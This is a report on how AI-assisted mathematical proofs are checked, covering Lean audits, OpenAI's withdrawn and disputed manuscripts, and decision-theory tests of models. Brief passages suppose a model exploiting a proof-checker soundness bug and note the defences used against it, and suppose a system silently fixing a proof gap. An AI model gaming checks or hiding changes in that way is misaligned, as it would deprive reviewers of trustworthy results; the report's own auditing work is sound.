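Here C and K are constants that do not depend on F. To control m derivatives of N⁻¹F, the prose version needs four additional derivatives of F and the Lean version needs five. The Lean bound is therefore weaker and does not imply the one in the paper.

The difference comes from how the two proofs add up an infinite series. Both split F into waves, each with a frequency k given by two whole numbers.

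1. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the size of its waves shrinks at least as fast as 1/(1 + |k|)ᵐ⁺⁴, up to a constant.
2. Taking m derivatives multiplies the size of a wave by at most a constant times (1 + |k|)ᵐ.
3. Applying N⁻¹ multiplies it by at most a constant times 1 + |k|.
4. The result shrinks like 1/(1 + |k|)³, which is fast enough for the sum over all pairs of whole numbers to be finite.

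The Lean proof uses a series that shrinks like the fourth power instead of the third, so it needs one more derivative. The prose calculation is standard and gives the bound in the paper, so this mismatch is not a sign of an error. Bastounis and colleagues show that Lean did not check this bound, but they make no claim about whether OpenAI's prose proof is correct.

Another of their examples supports their argument better. To bound the effect of pressure, OpenAI's paper cites a published theorem about an operation called the Riesz transform. The Lean proof doesn't use this theorem and reaches a different bound, so it would have compiled even if the paper had misapplied the theorem. This is a realistic worry, because First Proof's referees found that misapplied theorems are a common fault in proofs written by models.

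How much the mismatches matter depends on what a reader wants from the paper. A reader who only wants to know whether the main theorem is true can rely on the Lean proof, once people have checked that its formal statement matches the theorem. But anyone who wants to reuse a lemma from the prose should check that the Lean proof includes it in the same form, or check the argument by hand.

A translation that follows the paper closely does provide evidence about the written proof. Theo is designed to produce such translations, and experts confirmed that its translations of the seven papers followed the original proof strategies. While checking one of the papers, Theo found a gap in a proof published at STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. A system that was free to replace the argument might have repaired the gap without reporting it.

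### A theorem on the difficulty of faithful translation

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully. Their argument uses a text that defines a number without showing that it exists. Suppose a textbook lists all polynomials with whole-number coefficients in the variables n, x₁, …, xₖ, and picks one of them, p. It then proceeds as follows:

- It defines m as the smallest natural number n for which p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ.
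- It sets r = 1/(m + 1).
- It remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

The last line is school algebra, but it makes sense only if m exists. For p = x₁ + x₂ − n, m does not exist, because x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 is a solution for every n. Lean can still accept a translation, because Mathlib's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. That makes r equal to 1 and the algebra correct, so a sentence that was meaningless in the original is true in the translation.

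A translator that never made this mistake would have to determine whether m exists. Bastounis and colleagues prove that, with nine or more variables x, no program can determine this for every polynomial. Polynomial equations can encode computer programs, so for any program there is a polynomial p such that p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has a solution exactly when the program stops on input n. For this polynomial, m exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input.

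Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will stop. Whether m exists is a harder question, because it concerns infinitely many inputs at once. A program could not answer it for every polynomial even if it could look up whether any given program stops on any given input. Bastounis and colleagues extend the proof to definitions with more layers of "for every" and "there is", each of which makes the question harder. They base their statement that faithful translation is "harder than any computational problem" on this extension.

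The theorem rules out a translator that handles every such text, never makes a mistake, and always either gives a faithful translation or declares that none exists. A useful translator does not have to meet these conditions. Papers normally prove that the objects they define exist, and a model can translate that proof along with the rest. If the proof is missing, the model can report that it could not determine whether the object exists. Mathematicians have no general method for deciding such questions either. The theorem does not predict how often models mistranslate ordinary papers. The audits and Lin and colleagues' test are better evidence of that.

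### A full audit of the Riemann hypothesis proof

No such mismatch could arise with Levent Alpöge's claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because there was no prose proof to compare with the code. Alpöge posted a four-page note and the Lean code, with no paper (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The code had 17 million lines in 175,187 files, far more than anyone could read. The Lean and Mathlib communities judged it by four questions that Xena had published eight days earlier.

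| Question | How the communities answered it |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement correct? | Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted it as part of Mathlib. |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof. |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two independent programs compared its theorem with a separate file that contained the statement and imported only Mathlib. |
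| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted the exported proof. |

The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* explains that others can compile a Lean project independently because it includes files that fix the exact versions of Lean and its libraries. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, published the logs of one set of checks, run with the help of Claude Code. By the evening of the release, Sutherland had compiled every file without errors and found that the proof used only the three standard axioms. The copy of Mathlib matched the official one byte for byte, so nobody had altered a definition in it.

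Sutherland also ran other kernels. One, nanoda, written in the programming language Rust, accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes. Another, con-leche, accepted about 1.5 million definitions and theorems in just over three minutes. A third, lean4lean, reached its limit on computing steps in five files but accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit. Older versions of two checkers did not support one construction in the proof, so they could not process it. Sutherland recorded this separately because a checker that cannot process a proof has not found an error in it.

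The communities took two further precautions, which address the worry that a model might have exploited a soundness bug. They ran the kernels on an exported copy that contained only data, so malicious code hidden in the original could not interfere. They also used con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, which both come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false theorem as long as standard set theory is consistent.

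People had to read very little, because Mathlib's statement fits on one line. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* explains it clause by clause. In ordinary language, if the Riemann zeta function equals zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then s has real part 1/2. Without the clause about even numbers, the statement would be false, because the function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on.

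The clause about 1 shows why experts had to examine even this one line. ζ is undefined at 1, but Mathlib has to assign it a value there, which happens to be about −0.977. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that produced the statement. When Loeffler first announced it, the clause was missing, and Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. Without the clause, the formal statement would have been trivially false if the arbitrary value had been 0. Since the value is not 0, the clause turned out to make no logical difference.

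Alpöge's code also proves the corresponding statements for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to ζ. The formal versions of these statements were new, so fewer people had examined them. Together with the statement about ζ and the list of axioms, they come to roughly twenty lines. One condition in them requires the real part of s to be strictly greater than 0. If it allowed 0, the statement would be false, because some of these functions have zeros with real part 0.

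The rest of the 17 million lines is proof, which the kernels checked. An odd or useless lemma cannot make the main theorem false, so people could skip the lemmas. They had to read only the statements and trust the definitions behind them, which were all in Mathlib. Few research results are this easy to audit. Browning and colleagues rated 207 papers from the *Annals of Mathematics* by how hard their main theorems would be to state in Lean. They placed only 40 at the easiest level, where Mathlib already has every definition. For 30 others, writing the definitions would be a major research project, and someone would then have to check those definitions too.

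### Auditing a whole paper

A paper may contain dozens of lemmas and theorems, and its Lean code may cover only some of them. Venturim and colleagues built LeanTrail to work out which. For each definition, lemma and theorem in the paper, the program selects 20 possible counterparts in the code, and a model judges whether any of them has the same meaning. A conventional program separately traces everything the counterpart depends on and looks for missing proofs. The model does not receive the results of this search, and its answer cannot change them, so a mistake by the model cannot cause an unproved statement in the code to be marked as proved.

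LeanTrail then puts each item into one of five categories:

- **Formalized:** the Lean statement matches the paper and its proof is complete.
- **Statement only:** the statement matches, but the proof is incomplete.
- **Partial:** the closest statement differs from the paper in some important way.
- **Blueprint only:** the result appears in the project's written plan but not in the code.
- **Missing:** nothing matches.

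Venturim and colleagues compared LeanTrail's output with human judgments of 98 items from three projects. LeanTrail chose the right category about 92% of the time with either of two models. But half of the items were missing from the code, and LeanTrail rarely got those wrong. Its mistakes were mostly about whether a statement fully matched the paper, which matters most to a reader.

The two models also made different kinds of mistakes. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, 17.9% of the items that LeanTrail reported as formalized were not. With GPT-6 Sol, all such reports were correct, but LeanTrail recognized only 52.4% of the items that were formalized. Only seven of the 98 items were fully formalized, so these percentages are rough. GPT-6 Sol's mistakes are safer because they lead people to reread good statements instead of trusting bad ones.

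Mickus and Petkevičius's system, ProofVMM, gives each theorem two grades. The technical level measures how complete the Lean proof is:

| Level | What exists |
|---|---|
| 0 | A claim in prose |
| 1 | A Lean statement without a proof |
| 2 | A proof that still depends on unproved lemmas or on other shortcuts |
| 3 | A complete proof that the kernel accepts, with only standard axioms |
| 4 | A proof that also meets Mathlib's standards and has passed review by its maintainers |

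The credited level also depends on whether the Lean statement is the intended one. If it is, the two levels are normally the same. If the Lean statement covers only a special case, the credited level can't exceed 2, and if it is weaker in some other way or about something different, the credited level is 0. A complete proof of the square-root theorem for numbers of at least 1 would therefore have technical level 3 and credited level 0.

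Mickus and Petkevičius applied these grades to a project on Prove2Me, a platform where people and AI systems formalize mathematics together. The project's contributors are looking for ways to multiply n-digit numbers in fewer than about n log n steps. They had divided the work into ten missions, and the platform marked five as "Proved". Three of the five established their full claims, and the other two proved only special cases. Mickus and Petkevičius did not rerun the Lean proofs, so even the three successes depend on the platform's check.

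In one session, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash worked on an open target from the project. The model produced 21 theorems that the kernel accepted, but none was part of a proof of the target, which was still open at the end of the session.

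## Published AI-assisted papers that were corrected, withdrawn or disputed

Some AI-assisted papers turned out to contain errors only after their release. Others drew complaints about credit or novelty although nobody had found a mathematical mistake in them. A complaint about credit can be justified without making the theorem any less likely to be true, so the two need separate treatment. Even complaints about the mathematics differ in weight. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, sort them into four groups:

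- **Confirmed error:** someone has established a false statement, an invalid inference, a violated hypothesis or a counterexample.
- **Unresolved gap:** a necessary step lacks enough justification for others to check it.
- **Expository omission:** a derivation is missing, but a reader can supply it without changing the claim.
- **Verification incomplete:** the reviewer has not checked deeply enough to judge the step either way.

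### OpenAI's October 2026 release

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in 372 groups, one per problem. An internal model wrote them after OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The manuscripts credit OpenAI and name no human authors. About 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs. None of the papers had been peer reviewed, and Xie notes in *What the Machine Invented* (2026) that OpenAI's catalogue of the Lean proofs listed their review status as "unchecked".

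OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. According to its change log, as quoted in Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in the other two. One of the three concerned Weil classes on eight-dimensional abelian varieties, a test case for the Hodge conjecture, which is that certain features of a geometric shape always come from smaller shapes defined by polynomial equations.

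Many constructions need two terms to cancel, so a wrong sign can destroy them. In the simplest case, x − x is 0 for every x, but x + x is 0 only when x is 0. An author who writes minus where the calculation gives plus will believe that a condition always holds when it almost never does. The surrounding prose can still look normal, and the mistake carries over to every later paper that relies on the construction.

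OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts. A Chinese news report, 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), lists the changes as repairs to proofs, corrected statements, clearer assumptions and dependencies, and one outdated citation. A spokesperson told reporters that OpenAI corrects errors where it can and withdraws papers it can't repair, as other researchers do.

The Association for Human Mathematics, a group of professional mathematicians, also objected to the release for reasons unrelated to errors. It said nobody in the field had asked for this work, called the simultaneous posting of more than 700 files a show of power, and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Terence Tao reposted the statement.

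### Why 17 of 722 is not an error rate

OpenAI withdrew or revised 17 of the 722 manuscripts (2.4%) within days. People can't have checked all 722 in that time, since some run to 170 or even 200 pages, so 2.4% is not an error rate.

At least 17 manuscripts needed some change. The share is uncertain because the change log records the problems people found but not how many manuscripts they read. If careful readers checked only 50 manuscripts and all 17 changes came from those, the share needing a change would be 34%; if they checked every manuscript, it would be 2.4%.

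The number of revised or withdrawn papers also isn't quite the number of mathematical errors. A revision that updates a citation or spells out an assumption may not change whether the proof is sound. The three withdrawals all came from a single mistake, so counting papers counts that mistake three times.

### What later checks of the October papers found

Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, reports that a checking program called OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. The preprints claim progress on central problems, including the Kakeya problem in four dimensions and the trilinear Hilbert transform. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed. The main conclusions still held after revision.

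OSVerify uses one copy of a model to split a proof into smaller and smaller pieces and suggest possible errors in each. Another copy examines one suggested error at a time and classifies it as unreal, minor or substantial. The design relies on the observation that models often can't find an error but can recognize it once someone points it out. In a test on solutions to First Proof's problems, with a weak open-weight model in both roles, OSVerify rejected 58% of the wrong solutions while rejecting at most 5% of the correct ones. Under the same 5% limit, a vote among 16 ordinary judgments by that model rejected 36% of the wrong solutions.

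Neither 11 out of 11 nor 17 out of 722 can be read as an error rate. Liu, who helped develop OSVerify, describes the eleven papers only as claims about central problems, which suggests that the team chose them for their prominence. Long proofs of famous conjectures also have more steps where a mistake can occur. Still, the result makes it hard to believe that the 17 changes had dealt with most of the errors.

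Liu's notes also describe two papers from outside OpenAI in which OSVerify found errors that other models had missed:

- Q. Tang used GPT-6 Pro to draft a proof that two constructions in representation theory, the Mirković–Vilonen basis and the theta basis, coincide. OpenAI's Codex reviewed the draft, and OSVerify then found a major error in it. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found another error, which broke the proof again.
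- Chi, Liu and Nie used AI to prove the Manin constant conjecture, a question in number theory that had been open for more than 55 years. Twelve rounds of checks by Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Codex found no error in an early draft. OSVerify found one that affected three places, and suggested repairs.

In the Manin case, OSVerify ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model than the GPT-6 Astra that Codex had used, so a more thorough procedure can make up for a weaker model. Both accounts of OSVerify's success come from its developers, and Liu does not report how often it raised false alarms on these papers. The accounts still give a reason to distrust an acknowledgment such as "several models checked this proof and found no errors", which would have been true of the Manin draft after twelve rounds.

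### OpenAI's ten results of August 2026

OpenAI had published a smaller collection, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, on August 1. It includes a tighter bound on how densely balls can fill high-dimensional space and the first example of a group that is not sofic, meaning that permutations of finite sets cannot approximate it. According to OpenAI, an internal version of its Astra model produced the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then wrote Lean proofs of the main results.

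Sienicki and Sienicki collected 18 reports on the ten chapters. None of them identifies a confirmed error in a main result. Most chapters have two or three reports, but three have only one. The reports differ in depth. For example, one reviewer of the first chapter recalculated its central constant, about 0.604, but did not rederive all the estimates behind it. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against treating the 18 reports as the work of 18 independent reviewers. They disclose that they organized the project, wrote some of the reports and used AI to prepare the audit.

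The eighth chapter, on Ehrhart's volume conjecture, is the least settled. The conjecture says that if a convex shape in n dimensions has its center of mass at a grid point and contains no other grid point in its interior, its volume is at most (n + 1)ⁿ/n!. One reviewer asked for minor revisions. The other asked for major ones because several analytic steps were too compressed to check. Neither found a mistake. Sienicki and Sienicki classify the chapter as incompletely verified, with possible gaps in the presentation. As with OpenAI's Navier-Stokes paper, the Lean proof does not show whether the prose argument is complete.

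Other researchers soon published related theorems, which support OpenAI's results to different degrees.

| OpenAI's result | Later work | Support for OpenAI's result |
|---|---|---|
| A group that is not sofic | Two papers use or adapt the method to construct more such groups. | Specialists understood the method well enough to use it, but did not check every line. |
| Connes's rigidity conjecture is false | Another mathematician found a separate counterexample. | The conjecture is false even if OpenAI's proof has a flaw. |
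| Finding a nearby point of a lattice is hard | A later theorem proves a stronger version. | The stronger theorem implies OpenAI's, if both use the same definitions and assumptions. |
| Ehrhart's volume conjecture is true | A later paper identifies the shapes that reach the maximum volume. | It does not check OpenAI's proof of the maximum. |

The lattice result has the most direct support. A lattice is a regular grid of points, and the task is to find a grid point not much farther from a given target than the nearest one. According to OpenAI's theorem, it is hard to guarantee an answer within a factor of n^(1/400) of the shortest distance. The later theorem is the same statement with the much larger factor n^(1/8 − ε), for any small positive ε. A method that achieved the smaller factor would also achieve the larger one, so the later theorem implies OpenAI's.

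### A reported error that came from a lost overbar

The most specific objection to the ten results was itself mistaken. It concerned the chapter on quantum parallel repetition, which studies players who share entangled particles and play n copies of a game at once. Let D be a set of copies, W_D the event that the players win every copy in D, and Wᵢ the event that they win copy i. A lemma in the proof uses the condition

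(1/(n − |D|)) Σ P(W̄ᵢ | W_D) > δ,

where the sum runs over the copies outside D. The bar means "not", so W̄ᵢ is the event that the players lose copy i. In words, if the players have won everything in D, their average chance of losing one of the other copies is greater than δ.

Arguments of this kind usually proceed one copy at a time. If the players' average chance of losing a copy is greater than δ, there is at least one copy they lose with probability greater than δ. Adding that copy to D multiplies the probability of winning everything in D by less than 1 − δ. After k such steps, the probability is less than (1 − δ)ᵏ times what it was at the start, so the process can't continue for long unless the players are very unlikely to win all the copies.

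Sienicki and Sienicki had examined text that software extracted from the PDF, and the extraction had dropped the bar. Without the bar, the condition is that the average chance of winning is greater than δ. This holds even if the players are certain to win every remaining copy, in which case adding copies to D does not reduce the probability at all. They therefore reported that the lemma had its condition backward. Their objection was reasonable for the altered formula and could even have supported a counterexample.

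In August, after looking at the typeset manuscript, they withdrew the claim that the condition was reversed. If it had been reversed, the written argument would have needed repair, but Lean had already accepted a formal proof of the main theorem. Readers who hear of a serious error in an AI-written proof should therefore check which text the critic read. This also applies when the reviewer is a model, since models often receive extracted text, which can lose a sign, bar or subscript.

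### The dispute over Connes's rigidity conjecture

Another objection to the August results concerns what one of the formal proofs establishes. Mathematicians can build an algebra of operators, called a group von Neumann algebra, from any group. Different groups often give the same algebra, so the algebra usually forgets much of the group's structure. Alain Connes conjectured in the early 1980s that this never happens for two groups that both meet a pair of conditions:

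- The group has infinite conjugacy classes (ICC), which means that every element other than the identity has infinitely many conjugates, the elements obtained from it as g⁻¹xg.
- The group has Kazhdan's property (T), a condition that makes it very rigid in the ways it can act on other spaces.

A counterexample to the conjecture is a pair of groups that meet both conditions and have isomorphic algebras but are not themselves isomorphic (not the same group under different names). OpenAI's paper claims an infinite family of such pairs, and the company also published a Lean version. J. L. Nielsen has objected that the Lean version formalizes the conjecture incorrectly, so its counterexample does not disprove the actual conjecture.

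According to Sienicki and Sienicki, the formal theorem is that there is an infinite family of groups, no two of them isomorphic, whose algebras are all isomorphic. If the Lean statement also includes the ICC condition and property (T), and defines every term correctly, then any two members of the family refute the conjecture. Nielsen can be right only if one of those conditions is missing or one of the definitions is wrong. To settle this, someone who knows both Lean and operator algebras has to compare the definitions with the usual ones, because running the kernel again won't reveal either problem. The September audit does not discuss the objection.

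The conjecture is false in any case. In *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity* (2026), S. Zhou constructed two explicit groups that refute it, with disclosed help from GPT-5.6 Sol. *Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras*, a paper on Anthropic's website, gives another pair. Both groups in that pair combine Z⁴ (lists of four whole numbers) with Sp₄(Z) (a group of 4 × 4 matrices), but in different ways. *Lean Pool* (2026), a collection of Lean projects, lists a conditional formalization of Zhou's counterexample, which means that the Lean proof takes some of the required results as assumptions.

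OpenAI's stronger claim does not have the same support. In 2013 the operator algebraist Sorin Popa asked whether only finitely many ICC groups with property (T) can share an algebra. MathWorld cites OpenAI's infinite family as a negative answer. A negative answer requires infinitely many groups, so a pair is not enough. If the Lean statement is faulty, that answer depends on OpenAI's written proof, which only one report in the audit examined. That report found the construction sound.

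Specialists would also read less into the headline "Connes's conjecture disproved" than other readers might. Zhou explains that as mathematicians found many more groups with property (T), they had come to regard the original conjecture as too broad. They now distinguish it from a narrower version about higher rank lattices, a family of groups with strong geometric structure.

### Complaints about credit for the August results

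OpenAI's original announcement said that the ten problems had seen "no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Howlett reports in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that experts objected to this description of two of the results, and that OpenAI later changed the wording.

The paper on packing balls depends on an argument that the model presented as its own. Stephen Miller, a mathematician who had published the argument with a collaborator in 2016, accused OpenAI of effectively plagiarizing it. The key step in the paper on non-sofic groups combines ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Francesco Fournier-Facio, who studies such groups, thought that OpenAI's mathematicians had tried to credit these ideas properly in the paper, but he criticized the company's publicity for leaving them out. Andreas Thom, a co-author of the 2019 paper,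 called the new argument "creative and at the same time elementary".

Thom also asked OpenAI where the model had got its approach. According to The CyberSec Guru's *Did OpenAI’s Group Theory Breakthrough Come From a Mathematician’s Private ChatGPT Conversations?*, Thom and a colleague in Dresden had spent months on closely related problems and had used ChatGPT to test definitions and draft arguments. In November, Liu still described the use of researchers' unpublished work as a possibility that people in the field had raised. The fact that Thom and the colleague asked ChatGPT about similar problems does not show that their conversations reached the model, and independent discovery is plausible when the relevant ideas are already in print.

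A paper can be correct but misleading about what is new in it. Reviewers of the August chapter on the permanent, a function of matrices, thought its lower bounds were very likely correct but wanted a clearer distinction between its new constructions and the established methods it used. Xie found the same problem in the October papers, several of which rediscover known ideas without citing the earlier work.

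### The Erdős claim of October 2025

An overstated claim of novelty had embarrassed OpenAI a year earlier. Kevin Weil, then its vice president for science, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten Erdős problems, described as "previously unsolved", and had also made headway on another eleven. GPT-5 had found the solutions by searching existing papers, but the claim sounded as if it had proved new theorems. The Decoder reports that other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim.

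Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, pointed out the mistake. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash*, the site listed a problem as "open" if Bloom did not know of a solution, even if one existed. Weil deleted the post, and OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that the model had only found existing work. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing.

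No proof was wrong here, and the searches were useful because mathematicians had been treating solved problems as open. Matching a problem to an old paper that may state it in different terms takes work, which is why Tao and other mathematicians took the episode as evidence that models are useful for searching the literature. *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, a Bloomberg column (Olson, 2025), understates that work by dismissing the results as answers scraped from the internet.

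The same kind of error recurred in January 2026, when GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems and another AI system formalized them in Lean. Liu notes that one of the problems, number 397, turned out to be a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Lean could confirm the proof but could not determine whether the result had already been published.

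Four months later, an OpenAI model did settle a well-known open Erdős problem. It disproved his conjecture that the number of pairs at distance exactly 1 among n points in the plane grows only slightly faster than n. Unlike with Weil's post, nine mathematicians, including Bloom, checked the argument and rewrote it in a shorter form. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, also traces the argument's crucial ideas to earlier work by several groups of number theorists.

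### Three other cases from 2025

In June 2025 a paper by Apple researchers, *The Illusion of Thinking*, reported that the accuracy of AI reasoning models collapsed on puzzles above a certain size. Alex Lawsen replied with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, written largely by Claude Opus and at first listing the model as an author. The reply correctly noted that Apple's team had marked models as failing some river-crossing puzzles that have no solution. It also argued that models had run out of space when solving the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves with N disks, but it miscalculated the space needed. It multiplied five tokens (short pieces of text) by the square of the number of moves, although the length of a single list of moves is proportional to the number of moves. For 10 disks, its formula gives about 5.2 million tokens, while listing the 1,023 moves at five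 tokens each takes about 5,100. Readers pointed out mistakes after the reply had spread widely online, and Lawsen explained that it had begun as a joke.

The physicist Stephen Hsu published a paper in *Physics Letters B* later that year whose main idea came from GPT-5. It derives conditions under which changes to quantum mechanics would remain compatible with relativity. Hsu used separate model runs to generate and check the steps. Other physicists, including Jonathan Oppenheim, disputed how new the idea was and whether the conditions tested what they were meant to test. Hsu defended the paper. This disagreement is harder to resolve than one about a sign error because the critics can accept the algebra and still reject the physical interpretation.

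At the University of Luxembourg, Diez, da Maia and Nourdin published a record of an experiment in which they caught GPT-5's errors before publishing the result. They asked GPT-5 to strengthen a theorem about when certain random quantities approach a normal distribution by adding how fast they approach it. GPT-5 found a workable approach but got a formula wrong, which would have invalidated the proof. It corrected the formula after the mathematicians, who knew the subject well enough to know which formula to question, asked about it. Without their record of the exchange, readers would have seen only the corrected theorem.

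### How errors spread, and what the cases leave out

Other papers can inherit an error before anyone finds it, as two of OpenAI's withdrawn manuscripts did. Mathematicians have already begun to build on the October release. Xie used a lemma from an OpenAI paper about circuits, which are simple models of computation, to extend that paper's result from circuits with three layers to circuits with any larger fixed number of layers. If the lemma turned out to be false, the proof of the extended theorem would fail too. Xie's survey of 38 of the 372 groups does not certify the proofs it describes.

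Formal proofs make this kind of reuse safer. *Kaplansky's conjectures fail for torsion-free hyperbolic groups in positive characteristic* (2026) takes several lemmas from OpenAI's Lean code, where the kernel has checked them. One lemma requires the points of a graph to have at least 7 connections, but the new paper's prose states the condition as at least 5. The paper points out the mismatch and explains that it does no harm because the points of every graph it uses have more than 7. A mathematician copying the lemma from prose might not have noticed the difference.

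Summaries can also introduce errors. Xie had an AI system read each group of papers and describe its main ideas. A later review corrected some of the theorem statements, assumptions and counts in those descriptions. Anyone relying on the uncorrected descriptions could have attributed a false claim to a correct paper, much as Sienicki and Sienicki did with the lost overbar.

Case reports are good evidence of how mistakes happen, because each can trace one mistake from its source to its correction, but they can't show how common mistakes are. Papers become cases when someone finds a problem and makes it public, and experts are much more likely to read a claimed proof of a famous conjecture than a routine lemma in an obscure paper. The record therefore omits wrong proofs that nobody reads, correct proofs that people use without comment, and drafts that their authors repaired before posting.

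Failed attempts are missing too. Willison (2026) noted in *1st August 2026* that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it tried before announcing its ten results. OpenAI gave the total for October, but we can't tell from it how often the model admitted failure on the rest and how often it wrote a wrong proof that OpenAI discarded.

To estimate an error rate, specialists would have to choose papers at random and check each one completely. If they checked 50 of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts this way and found no serious error, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of the collection had one. They would also need to record which manuscripts share a construction, so that one sign error repeated in three manuscripts would not be counted as three separate errors.

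## Tests of philosophical and conceptual reasoning

Nobody has checked a random sample of AI-assisted philosophy papers, so their error rate is unknown. There is much less evidence than for mathematics, where referees can usually agree on whether a proof works. Ethicists disagree about particular cases, general principles and whole frameworks. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes how this limited MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical ethicist's verdicts how to give advice. The program needed one definite verdict for each case, so it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed.

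Philosophers also rarely concede errors the way Edward Nelson did over the Peano axioms. OpenAI accepted that some of its mathematics manuscripts needed changing, so people could count the ones it withdrew or revised. Philosophers usually reply to objections, and readers then disagree about the replies.

Researchers have therefore measured what they can score, such as answers to the few questions with agreed answers, people's ratings of models' arguments, and agreement between models and human judges.

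### Newcomb's problem

Decision theory, the study of rational choice, has some questions of the first kind. One of its main disputes is about Newcomb's problem, which *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) summarizes. You can take just an opaque box, or both that box and a transparent one that holds $1,000. A very accurate predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both.

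Evidential decision theory (EDT) treats your choice as evidence about what the predictor did. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take one box get an average of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and people who take both get an average of $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000, so under EDT, taking one box is better. In causal decision theory (CDT), only the effects of your choice count. Your choice can't change whether the million is in the box, and taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more either way, so under CDT, taking both is better.

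Anyone who knows the decision theories will agree on what each one recommends, but philosophers still disagree about which is right. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) criticizes some of them for giving little argument for their view. It cites James Joyce, who wrote that he was "convinced" that causal decision theory is right about Newcomb's problem but gave no formal reason.

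Caspar Oesterheld and coauthors used this difference to build a dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems. Capability questions have an answer that all sides accept, such as what EDT recommends in a given case. Attitude questions ask which theory a model favors. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) credits Oesterheld and coauthors with discovering that more capable models tend to favor EDT more. Anthropic found the same trend in 2026 when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7.

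This trend is weak evidence for EDT. A model that does well on the capability questions presumably understands the theories better, which is a reason to take its attitude more seriously. But developers train their models on overlapping texts with similar methods, so many models could lean toward EDT for reasons unrelated to its merits.

Attitudes are also hard to measure. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a LessWrong discussion of the Opus 4.7 results, describes a test question in which Alice asks her AI assistant whether a program for training an AI agent will behave as she wants. The assistant notices that the program will make the agent act more in line with CDT than with EDT, and the question is whether it must warn her. Opus 4.7 answered "No" all four times, which counts as the CDT answer. But a supporter of EDT could also answer "No", for instance because Alice may not care which theory her agent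 follows. According to the discussion, including such questions makes a model's support for EDT look lower than it is.

### Reasoning about a similar player

Kundu and colleagues tested how nine models act on these ideas in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each of the two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A player who follows CDT defects, while one who follows EDT may cooperate with a player who thinks the same way, because their own cooperation is then evidence that the other player will cooperate too.

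The researchers told each model how similar it was to the other player, on a scale from 0% to 100%, and recorded ten decisions at each level. Six models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. The older GPT-4o chose fairly randomly throughout.

Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a similarity score of 80%, but never at higher scores. Neither theory supports this pattern. Under CDT, the model should defect at every score. Under EDT, any reason to cooperate with a player who is 80% similar is a stronger reason to cooperate with an exact copy. A reader can therefore fault the model's decisions without knowing which theory is right.

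Kundu and colleagues also read the models' written reasoning. Several models treated the similarity score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice. The score alone did not specify what the other player would do otherwise, so these models had to make an assumption. Most often they assumed the other player would defect, but in a few cases they assumed it would do the opposite of whatever they did.

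This assumption can decide the answer. Suppose, with invented payoffs, that each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The similarity score is 60%.

| If the other player does not make the same choice, it will | Average from cooperating | Average from defecting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| defect | 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 | 1 | Cooperate |
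| do the opposite | 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.6 | Defect |

Cooperating is better when the score is above about 33% under the first assumption, or about 71% under the second. A model could do all its arithmetic correctly and still reach a conclusion that depends on an assumption it never justified.

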